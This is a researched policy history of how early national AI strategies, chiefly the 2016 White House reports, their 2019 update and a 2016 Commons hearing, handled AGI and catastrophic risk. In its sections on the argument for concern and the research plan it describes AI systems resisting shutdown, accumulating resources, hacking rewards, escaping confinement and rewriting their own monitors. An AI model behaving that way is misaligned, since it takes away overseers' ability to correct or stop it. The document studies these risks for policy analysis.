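# Artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk in the first national AI strategies, 2016–2020

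## What governments could know about advanced AI in 2016

Between 2016 and 2020 several dozen governments published their first plans for artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence. A few, including those from the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons, considered machines at least as capable as people and the catastrophes that some researchers thought such machines might cause. The White House, for one, held that this danger should not drive policy. Nearly all the other governments planned for systems that do one job at a time, such as reading scans or steering cars.

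Whether that choice was sensible depends partly on what officials could have read by 2016. A fair amount was available, and not all of it supported the same conclusion.

### The terms

*Narrow AI*, which some strategies call weak AI, is built for one kind of task. A phone translation app, for example, can translate a menu but cannot book a table. All the AI in use in 2016 was narrow.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person at every kind of mental work. A single AGI program could keep a shop's accounts, plan a family holiday and learn a new office job from the handover notes. The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the US National Science and Technology Council, uses the term "General AI"; other documents use "strong AI".

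*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It would outperform lawyers, chemists and generals as decisively as chess programs already outperform grandmasters.

In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI makes substantial changes to its own software, so that each version can build a better one. If this happens very fast, it is called an *intelligence explosion*.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system.

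A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as that of the 1918 influenza pandemic, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. An *existential risk*, such as a very large asteroid impact, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

*Value alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. For example, a heating controller told to cut the gas bill is misaligned if it does so by letting the pipes freeze, because it follows its owner's instruction but not the owner's intent.

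### The argument for concern

The best-known case for worry in 2016 came from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its argument starts with the claim that if people can build a system of roughly human ability, that system can also do AI research, and may produce a successor better at it than its makers were. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) described the possible result as growth well beyond human ability, perhaps at an accelerating rate.

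An AI system can be good at reaching a bad goal, and engineers find it hard to write down what people want. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which cites Bostrom's book repeatedly, gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best plan is to empty its bin on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. A designer can fix that by rewarding a clean floor instead, but a system that acts across many parts of life would need further fixes with no obvious end. They pointed out that nobody can turn even a body of law into a formal goal, and that legislators write laws for readers who already share their background values. A capable system that learns from rewards might also try to manipulate the reward signal itself.

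The last step of the argument is that switching a system off and rewriting it, the usual way to fix a bad instruction in ordinary software, may not work. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown or alteration, even without malice or a survival instinct, because either would leave the task undone. For much the same reason, it may gather resources, information and freedom of action, which help with almost any task. If such a system is also more capable than the people trying to stop it, they lose control of it, and at worst humanity does not survive.

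Every step of the argument is open to doubt. The main association of AI researchers convened a panel in 2008–09 that was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, although its members wanted more research on the idea. Designers might manage to build systems that accept correction, and Russell and colleagues thought work on this looked tractable. The argument also gives no date. Russell and colleagues answered that a non-negligible chance of building advanced AI is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This is a good reason to pay for research, but a finance ministry would have noticed that it does much less to justify anything expensive or restrictive.

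### What officials had to read

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among the speakers. All three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sat on the organising committee. The organisers admitted no press, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission, so civil servants who did not attend learned of the meeting mainly through an open letter.

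The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for research to make AI do what people want while avoiding "potential pitfalls". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January and puts the early signatories at over 70. More than 8,000 people had signed by the time Russell and colleagues' paper, which has the same title as the letter and sets out the research it called for, was in circulation. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in machine learning, in which software finds its rules in data. The letter is mild and does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The paper covers the shutdown problem and the intelligence explosion in its second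 half, after pages on job markets, liability for self-driving cars and software verification. An official could read the letter and note the signatures without learning that anyone feared losing control of a machine.

A more visible result came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, called it a milestone reached a decade earlier than many had predicted, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. Lee was less impressed and told reporters that people could still challenge the program, according to Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. The result showed that experts' forecasts for a well-defined goal could be ten years too late. It showed little about AGI, since AlphaGo played only Go and had probably needed about a hundred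 million practice games, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life.

Three months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented safety as ordinary engineering. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It might throw away a mobile phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because its owners cannot check every decision. It might push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing such accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tended to make the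 discussion speculative. They also expected the same problems to matter more as systems gained autonomy. The vase and the disabled vision are small-scale examples of Bostrom's misspecified goal, and a government could fund work on them without holding any view about AGI.

The document most clearly meant for governments was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016. It was the first panel report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University hosts and which appoints a new panel every five years. The report, written by a panel of seventeen, lists local, national and international governments among its intended readers. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to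 in the near future. Existing systems each did one task, after years of specialised work.

The committee that set up the panel had asked about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which left out military uses, and the panel then chose eight areas to examine, such as transport and health care. Within those limits, the panel's conclusion of "no imminent threat" was reasonable, but it leaves open what might come after 2030. In one place the panel went further and wrote, without giving an argument, that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Russell and colleagues recorded that AI100's own founding plan had listed loss of control of AI systems as a subject for study.

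Officials in Washington also heard from experts in person. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported on two public meetings at which many speakers put near-term problems ahead of AGI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said there was ample time to deal with AGI later. When asked, he added that complex software would behave in unexpected ways more often. Etzioni had signed the open letter and sat on the AI100 panel. Someone could support safety research and still believe AGI was far off, so a government could infer little about urgency from the letter's signatures.

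### Two surveys of experts

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups to find out when the field expected "high-level machine intelligence" to exist. They defined this as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
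|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Across all groups, the median year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of machines reaching the human level was 2022, and the median year for a 90% chance was 2075. Respondents gave a median probability of 75% that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years of reaching that level, and 10% that they would do so within two years. In the survey, an "extremely bad" outcome meant an existential catastrophe.

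The headline date of 2040 depends a good deal on who answered. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts. Refusals may also have biased the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined to take part, called the questionnaire biased and said that writing it was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the missing replies had skewed the results.

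In May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its meetings, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) conducted a larger survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. The survey used a stricter definition, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority from society according to 48% of respondents, while 12% wanted it to have less. The paper came out in May 2017, too late for the first official reports but in time for most of the national strategies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022)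 reported a further round from late 2019, in which the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey.

Governments should not have given these numbers much weight, and the best evidence for that is in the surveys themselves. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, which is logically close to the same question, and the 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected human-level machines in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. The results also changed depending on whether respondents were asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance or for the chance by a given year. People with worked-out forecasts would not have given answers decades apart because the wording was different.

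The experts also lacked a forecasting record that justified trusting them. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of this sort tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and said they aimed to gauge perception. At a 2006 meeting of prominent AI researchers, 41% of those voting thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. A forecast based on such opinions could put an advance too early or too late, and the Go match had just shown the second kind of error.

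Officials could also summarize the surveys in very different ways. An official could truthfully report from Grace and colleagues' figures that AGI was probably more than four decades away, or that there was a one in ten chance of it before the end of 2025. The National Science and Technology Council, citing expert opinion, said "at least decades", though a footnote gives a range from 2030 to centuries. A typical date is enough for deciding when to retrain truck drivers, but the early end of the range matters more for a danger that might be irreversible, and survey respondents disagreed widely about the early end.

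### What a national AI strategy is

A national AI strategy sets out how a government plans to guide the development and use of AI across its departments. In *Building an AI World*, a review for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Kung (2020) counted 28 strategies by the end of January 2020, from 27 countries and the European Union, with 18 more in preparation. The count excludes general digital plans with only a chapter on AI.

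Some ministries write their national AI strategies themselves. Others have an expert committee or an outside body draft them, often with a public consultation before the cabinet approves a text. Canada chose CIFAR to develop and lead its strategy in 2017, and in Sri Lanka an association of software companies drafted a policy framework with two public bodies. Kung sorted the contents of the strategies into eight areas: research, talent, skills for the workforce, industrial policy, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, the government's own use of AI, and inclusion. The firmest commitments tended to concern data, talent and industry. Most strategies published after November 2018 came with no new money, or with money for only a few items. Long-term safety is not one of the eight areas, so a government that wanted to address AGI had to include it under research or ethics.

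A *first-wave strategy* is a government's first national plan or official report on AI, if it dates from 2016 to 2020. This definition is slightly broader than Kung's count and includes the 2016 White House and House of Commons reports, which came before most countries had a strategy in the strict sense. Six labels are enough to sort how these documents treat AGI or its risks. The sentences in the table are invented.

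| Label | A sentence that would earn it |
|---|---|
| No mention | "The ministry will pay for machine translation in hospitals." (The document has nothing on more general systems.) |
| Definition only | "Strong AI would match the human mind; this plan concerns weak AI." |
| Research aim | "Our institutes will lead the world in work towards human-level AI." |
| Dismissed | "Fears of machines taking over belong in the cinema." |
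| Acknowledged as a risk | "A system more capable than its operators might escape their control." |
| Given a measure | "The science agency will report every year on progress towards AGI." |

A document can have several labels. A government may define AGI, concede that it could be dangerous and then do nothing, or dismiss the danger on one page and fund research into it on another. A statement counts as a measure only if somebody has a duty to carry it out, so a hope that researchers will take care does not count.

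## The White House reports of 2016 and their 2019 update

The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and both discuss the possibility of machines more capable than people. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 October, covers policy. A companion plan sets priorities for federally funded research. The Trump administration updated the research plan in 2019, but not the policy report.

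### How officials prepared the policy report

The work began in May 2016, when the White House's science policy office (OSTP) announced public workshops on AI and a new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to study it. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the federal standards agency. Twenty departments and agencies belonged to it, including the Department of Labor and the Central Intelligence Agency. One of its duties was to watch for important technical milestones in AI.

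OSTP held five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, each with a university or another partner. They covered law (Seattle), social good (Washington), emerging uses (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. OSTP also asked for written comments of up to 2,000 words and received 161 by the 22 July deadline.

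The subcommittee drafted the report between May and September, according to Garris's 2017 slide presentation *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, so officials were writing while the workshops were under way. A higher committee of the council reviewed the text and agreed with it. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the cover letter.

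### What people worried about AGI asked for

OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains the full set of comments, and the first ones came mostly from members of the public. One person cited *The Terminator* and feared that a machine would not want anyone to turn it off. A truck driver expected to lose a job to automation. Another respondent wanted laws to put AI technology in the public domain, so that a few owners could not keep superintelligence for themselves. Specialists made some of the same points, but an official reading the comments in order would first have seen superintelligence presented mainly as a film plot.

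The specialists made more specific requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that researches AGI safety, reprinted excerpts from fourteen responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It chose responses about safety or the long term, so the selection shows what people with these concerns wanted, but not how many of the 161 respondents had such concerns.

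Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready". *Scalable oversight* means keeping a system behaving as intended when people can check only a little of its work. *Interruptibility* means designing a system so that it has no incentive to resist being halted. Work on *reward hacking* would prevent destructive shortcuts, such as causing problems to earn a reward for solving them. *Value learning* means working out what users want without asking them, even when they do not behave rationally.

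Other respondents also asked for research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted more public money for safety, because profits from AI would pay for further AI but not necessarily for work on its dangers. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought public funding could help researchers start on value alignment before serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted machine-learning researchers to learn to attack their own systems, as computer-security engineers do. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's old attempt to value a machine more intelligent than any person. Good multiplied an estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy by a million, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

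None of these people asked for a ban, licensing or a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI recommended against broad regulation and suggested incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race one another. The most restrictive idea in MIRI's selection came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still supervise them. The association also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence.

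Sceptics mostly objected to the way people talked about the subject. The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI came from a misunderstanding of what AI is. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. The National Science and Technology Council found a general consensus among respondents against broad regulation of AI research, so officials did not have to choose between MIRI and the Chamber of Commerce on that question. This helps explain why they came to believe that governments would do nearly the same things whether or not they were worried about the risk.

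### The verdict on superintelligence

The policy report deals with General AI, its term for AGI, in about a page. The National Science and Technology Council began by describing "a broad chasm" between narrow and General AI, and wrote that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little progress. A footnote explains that narrow AI is a collection of separate problems that each seemed to need its own methods, so no single solution could cover them all. This was a fair account of the field in 2016.

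The council forecast that artificial general intelligence was "at least decades" away and presented this as the consensus of private-sector experts. It named no expert or survey, and the range in its footnote starts in 2030, only fourteen years after the report. The council used most of the footnote to warn against optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early predictions about machine translation were also much too hopeful.

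The footnote gives no example of experts underestimating progress, although the council had described one two pages earlier. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the 5% rate for people. The council wrote that the pace of progress in this period had surprised AI experts. If experts had recently underestimated progress as well as overestimated it, the forecast of "at least decades" needed a wider margin of error than the main text gives it.

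The council then described an intelligence explosion. It doubted that one was likely or even possible, and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually after passing the human level. Gradual growth would give people more time to react, but it would still lead to machines more intelligent than people.

The council gave the extinction scenario one short paragraph. In it, machines beyond human understanding or control might run many critical systems, leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council traced this fear to science fiction and to statements by industry leaders. It said "many researchers" held a more positive view, in which intelligent systems become helpers and teammates that work safely and ethically.

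The council's page describes the disagreement poorly. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, Soares had warned OSTP that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not what people had intended. He had also said that researchers' worries had little to do with films in which machines become conscious and rebel. The page leaves out his argument about goals, so a reader learns that a superintelligent machine might escape control but not why it would then do harm. The positive view does not answer the worry either, because safe and ethical helpers were what Bostrom and Soares wanted researchers to learn how to build.

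The council concluded that concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. A government would want self-driving cars to behave predictably and hospital software to resist hackers whether or not it feared superintelligence. The council thought the best preparation was to deal with the risks that AI already posed, such as breaches of privacy, and to fund research on "longer-term capabilities" and ways to manage them.

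This argument is stronger than the forecast because it does not depend on when General AI arrives. Even if the danger is real, a government loses nothing by treating it as a side issue, unless some useful precaution is both specific to superintelligence and slow to prepare. The word "almost" allows for such precautions. The most obvious candidate is research on longer-term capabilities, which a government with no worries about General AI would have much less reason to fund.

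The council ended the passage by conceding that prudence called for "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but held that this "should not be the main driver of public policy". It thus acknowledged a risk of extinction in an official document, but ranked it low.

### The milestones and the duty to watch for them

Fifteen pages later, the National Science and Technology Council returned to General AI in a section on monitoring progress, where it acknowledged that people predict technology badly. It cited one review that found forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review collected 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, most of which put General AI within the next twenty years.

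The council still thought surveys of experts were useful, especially if repeated often enough to show changes of opinion. Its example was the survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave at least a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040. The cover letter to the same report calls General AI "very unlikely" in the next twenty years, or before late 2036. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, since linear interpolation between its median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance gives a chance of about 40% by 2036.

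Holdren and Smith could have defended their letter by noting that the most cited AI authors in the survey gave a later date, and that the survey's definition of human-level machines required less than the full range of mental work. The council also called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. But it did not explain why it trusted an unnamed private-sector consensus over the one survey it cited. If forecasts beyond ten years are hardly better than chance, nobody should be very sure about the next twenty years.

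Monitoring progress is sensible because nobody can predict when General AI will arrive. At the workshops and other meetings, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that it was getting close. The researchers gave three kinds of answer.

| Kind of progress | Why it might be a sign of General AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | Narrow systems would widen gradually until one system could do many things | A robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning |
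| One method in place of several | AI relies on separate methods for separate problems, and General AI would unite them | A single method for a range of uses that used to need several |
| A solution to a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning | A system that can reuse what it has learned would not have to start each new task from nothing | A model trained to translate English into Spanish that then learns Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster |

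An official could check the housecleaning robot by watching it clean a house. Transfer learning and the merging of methods are matters of degree, and the council did not say how much of either should cause alarm.

The council followed the list with three recommendations. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee should monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and revise the list as knowledge advanced. It should also consider reporting to the public. Under Recommendation 11, the government should watch for milestones in other countries. Under Recommendation 12, companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including when they thought a milestone was likely to be reached soon.

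Of the three, only Recommendation 10 assigned monitoring to a particular body. That body already existed and had a duty to watch for milestones, so the recommendation counts as a concrete measure. Recommendation 12 relied on companies' goodwill, and the council itself warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and therefore harder to monitor.

Obama made much the same case for watching and waiting in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. With three to five decades' notice, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". This is a reasonable plan if somebody is watching the benchmarks. Otherwise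 later generations might get no notice, so Recommendation 10 is more important than readers would expect from its place on page 24.

### The research plan

The companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), also came from the National Science and Technology Council but had different authors. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force that wrote it. A few days after the plan's release, the Computing Community Consortium (2016), an American association of computing researchers, noted that it had received less press than the policy report. The plan is more specific about long-term safety than the policy report.

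The fourth of the plan's seven strategies is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The task force gave four reasons why this is difficult. Designers cannot test a system in every situation it may be used in. A system that keeps learning after its release may change in ways that are hard to predict. People may react to a system differently, which may affect its safety. The last reason is "goal misspecification", meaning that the goals people program may not match the goals they intended. This is the main idea missing from the policy report's page on superintelligence. A footnote in the plan's passage cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper by Russell and colleagues, and a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI.

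The fourth strategy ends with a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which starts from the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Software that rewrites itself is hard to make safe because testing one version may reveal little about the next. The task force called for four kinds of research on such systems.

Self-monitoring architectures would check whether a system still follows its designers' original goals. Suppose a program that manages a warehouse rewrites its own planning software every night. A built-in monitor could compare each morning's decisions with the original instructions and raise an alarm if the program was pursuing a different goal. The monitor would need protection, since a program that can rewrite its planner may also be able to rewrite its monitor.

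Confinement strategies would keep a system from being released while people are still evaluating it. The warehouse program might run for a month on a computer with no internet connection and control only a simulated warehouse. Confinement gives people time to test the system, but it has to hold against a system that may be good at finding ways out, and it ends when the owner puts the system to work.

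Value learning, which was also on Bostrom's list, would let a system infer what its users want. An assistant might notice that a user turns down every meeting at the hour when school finishes and, without being told, stop offering that hour. This addresses goal misspecification directly, because nobody has to write out every wish in advance. But people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. For example, someone who keeps missing the gym may still want to get fit.

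The task force's last item was value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification". Researchers would look for a mathematical guarantee that a system's values stay the same however often it rewrites itself. Such a guarantee would preserve bad values as well as good ones, so it is worth having only if the system's values, whether designed or learned, are right to begin with.

The paragraph does not include the work on interruptibility that Bostrom requested, though elsewhere the task force listed the ability to recover control among the features of systems that people trust. The paragraph shows that by October 2016 federal research managers knew the technical case for concern and took it seriously enough to write it into a national plan. But it specifies no agency, funding or deadline, so nobody had a duty to do the research.

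### Reactions in 2016

MIRI called the policy report "very promising" and found its recommendations on AGI reasonable. Although the council had given a low ranking to the outcome MIRI feared, it agreed with MIRI's call for research and its advice against broad regulation. MIRI also hoped that attention from the White House would lead to a deeper and longer discussion among researchers.

*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) was a much less friendly response. Bill Hibbard, who had published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, objected to the council's statement that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public. Hibbard argued that once people could manufacture intelligence,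 those with money would buy more of it and use it to make more money, and that a few very intelligent systems would end up making decisions in terms that ordinary people could not follow.

Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. Companies would object that this exposed their secrets, but the Volkswagen scandal had just shown that a respected firm could use hidden software to cheat on emissions tests. Hibbard also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

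These proposals challenge the council's main argument, because a worldwide search for powerful AI systems would waste money if such systems posed no danger, and so only governments worried about them would carry one out. In the essay, Hibbard does not show that the search was practical in 2016 or say what inspectors should have looked for.

### The 2019 update

In August 2018 the Trump administration told a committee of senior officials to update the research plan. A request for public comments drew nearly 50 responses, fewer than a third of the 2016 total, and none called for removing any of the seven strategies. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, improve access to data and computing, lead on technical standards and train workers.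 The new edition of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) followed in June and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry, universities and allies.

The 2019 update repeats the 2016 paragraph on long-term safety and value alignment word for word. This is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because the officials kept nearly all of the 2016 text and put their new material in shaded boxes at the head of each strategy. Still, the new administration, which had different priorities, could have removed the subject and did not. The officials also read the passage closely enough to correct the footnote on catastrophic AGI risk, which had garbled the name of one of the survey's authors.

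The new material on safety is mainly about attacks in which an opponent tricks a system into a wrong answer, corrupts the data it learns from, or extracts private information from it. It says that solutions "remain elusive". One passage, closer to the old paragraph, calls for methods for the safe evaluation and "containment" of AI, and for tests that can keep up with increasingly powerful systems.

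The 2019 update is more favorable to building general systems than the 2016 policy report. It describes "general-purpose AI", with the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence, as a long-term goal and calls for steady federal funding to reach it. The 2016 research plan had already listed general-purpose AI as a subject for research. The update thus treats AGI as an aim of federal science and, some sixteen pages later, as a reason for research into confinement.

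The 2019 update deals only with research and makes no policy recommendations, so it omits the judgment on superintelligence and the three recommendations on monitoring.

### Whether anyone kept watch, and where the money went

Recommendation 10 depended on a subcommittee whose charter, according to Garris, was due to expire on 31 July 2017, less than ten months after the report came out. Donald Trump won the presidential election the month after publication. By the time of Garris's presentation, a State Department official had replaced Felten as co-chair. Garris still listed milestones among the topics of the 2016 report, but they do not appear in the slides' list of the subcommittee's seven functions. The closest function is a duty to report to federal officials on AI in government and on developments in the private sector.

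The subcommittee continued in a different role. In the 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council described it as the operational arm of the new senior committee. Its listed tasks, which did not include watching for milestones, were to carry out that committee's instructions, maintain the research plan, and deal with policy issues in areas such as testing, standards and education.

The progress report on federal AI research that the White House released in November 2019 was an obvious place to mention any monitoring. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, an official summary by the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes the report as organised by strategy and then by sector. The summary mentions neither milestones nor General AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 23 agencies in the report and quoted its description of the contents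 as "highlights". The report covered work the government had funded, whereas Recommendation 10 called for an account of progress across the whole field.

The monitoring most likely lapsed with the change of administration. The official accounts from 2017 and 2019 contain no sign of a monitoring report or a revised list of milestones, and by 2019 the subcommittee's published duties no longer included the task. The monitoring could still have happened without leaving a public record, because Recommendation 10 required reports only to senior officials.

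AI research in general was easier to fund. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the National Science and Technology Council expected $1.2 billion for 2016. Its Recommendation 13 called for a steady increase, especially for basic and long-term work. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said at the New York workshop that the biggest worry was not having enough AI. Both administrations wanted more AI research, and the 2019 executive order made it a budget priority.

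The 2019 update shows much less progress on long-term safety. It lists work that agencies had begun since 2016 in support of the safety strategy. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles. IARPA had announced two programmes on the security of AI, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one to protect systems against deception. The Department of Defense had committed itself to leading in military ethics and AI safety. Some of this might also help with more advanced systems, since a program that an attacker can easily fool is unlikely to keep to its designers' goals. But the list includes no programme on confinement, value learning or software that rewrites itself, three years after the task force had called for research on all of them.

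## The British Parliament and government, 2016–2020

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House policy report. The committee had less power than the American officials. A select committee is a cross-party group of members of one House of Parliament that questions witnesses and makes recommendations. The government replies, but ministers are free to reject the recommendations. The Commons committee's comments on AGI in 2016, and those of a Lords committee in 2018, were advice to the government and not British policy.

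### The Commons hearing of May 2016

The committee opened an inquiry in March 2016 because ministers seemed to have little to say about the subject. MPs had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and it could not produce one. In its first submission, the government listed the experts and public bodies that were discussing the effects of AI but did not include itself. When MPs asked about its role, it said that this included "managing and mitigating any risks that might arise".

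The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is the transcript of a hearing on 24 May, at which MPs asked two panels how far off AGI was and whether people could control it. Nicola Blackwood, then the chair, began by quoting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who spoke for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, answered that general AI like that in films was "an extremely long way away".

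Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, later asked what he called the "Terminator" question, whether there was any danger, even in the middle distance, of AI getting out of control, and if not, why not. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied that too much science fiction would distract from jobs and growth. Jennings did not expect the prospect to trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to build such a machine. Stringer remarked that the panel was not ruling it out. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, said that using the technology well and regulating it properly would head off such scenarios "right away".

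Nelson's answer depended on regulators being able to check what a learning system will do, since they cannot otherwise promise to keep it under control. A few minutes earlier Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, had asked how to do this. Jennings replied that engineers can prove certain things about fixed software if they pay for the tools, but that for adaptive systems this was science that "we do not really know how to do in its general form". Nelson agreed and called it a fundamental problem. The panel's confidence therefore rested mostly on the belief that AGI was very far away.

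Dowd also wondered whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people. Buckingham pointed out that Asimov's stories are about how the laws fail. Nelson said that a research council workshop had replaced the laws with five principles.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, sat on the second panel. He told MPs that it was extremely hard to be confident about dates. Across several surveys, he said, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. When Blackwood repeated the 10% figure to the other witness, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, Moyes said he had no idea.

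Cotton-Barratt asked for very little legislation. He thought it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively and advised legislators not to try. But rules tend to last, so he wanted the rules that Parliament was about to make for ordinary systems to still work if machines became much more capable. For example, a hospital rule requiring a doctor to check the reasoning behind every automated diagnosis would fail once doctors could no longer follow that reasoning.

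Cotton-Barratt also asked for research. Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on verifying what advanced systems would do, or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly a shortage of people. For most technologies he would have thought it too early, because the research gets easier once there is something to test, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme.

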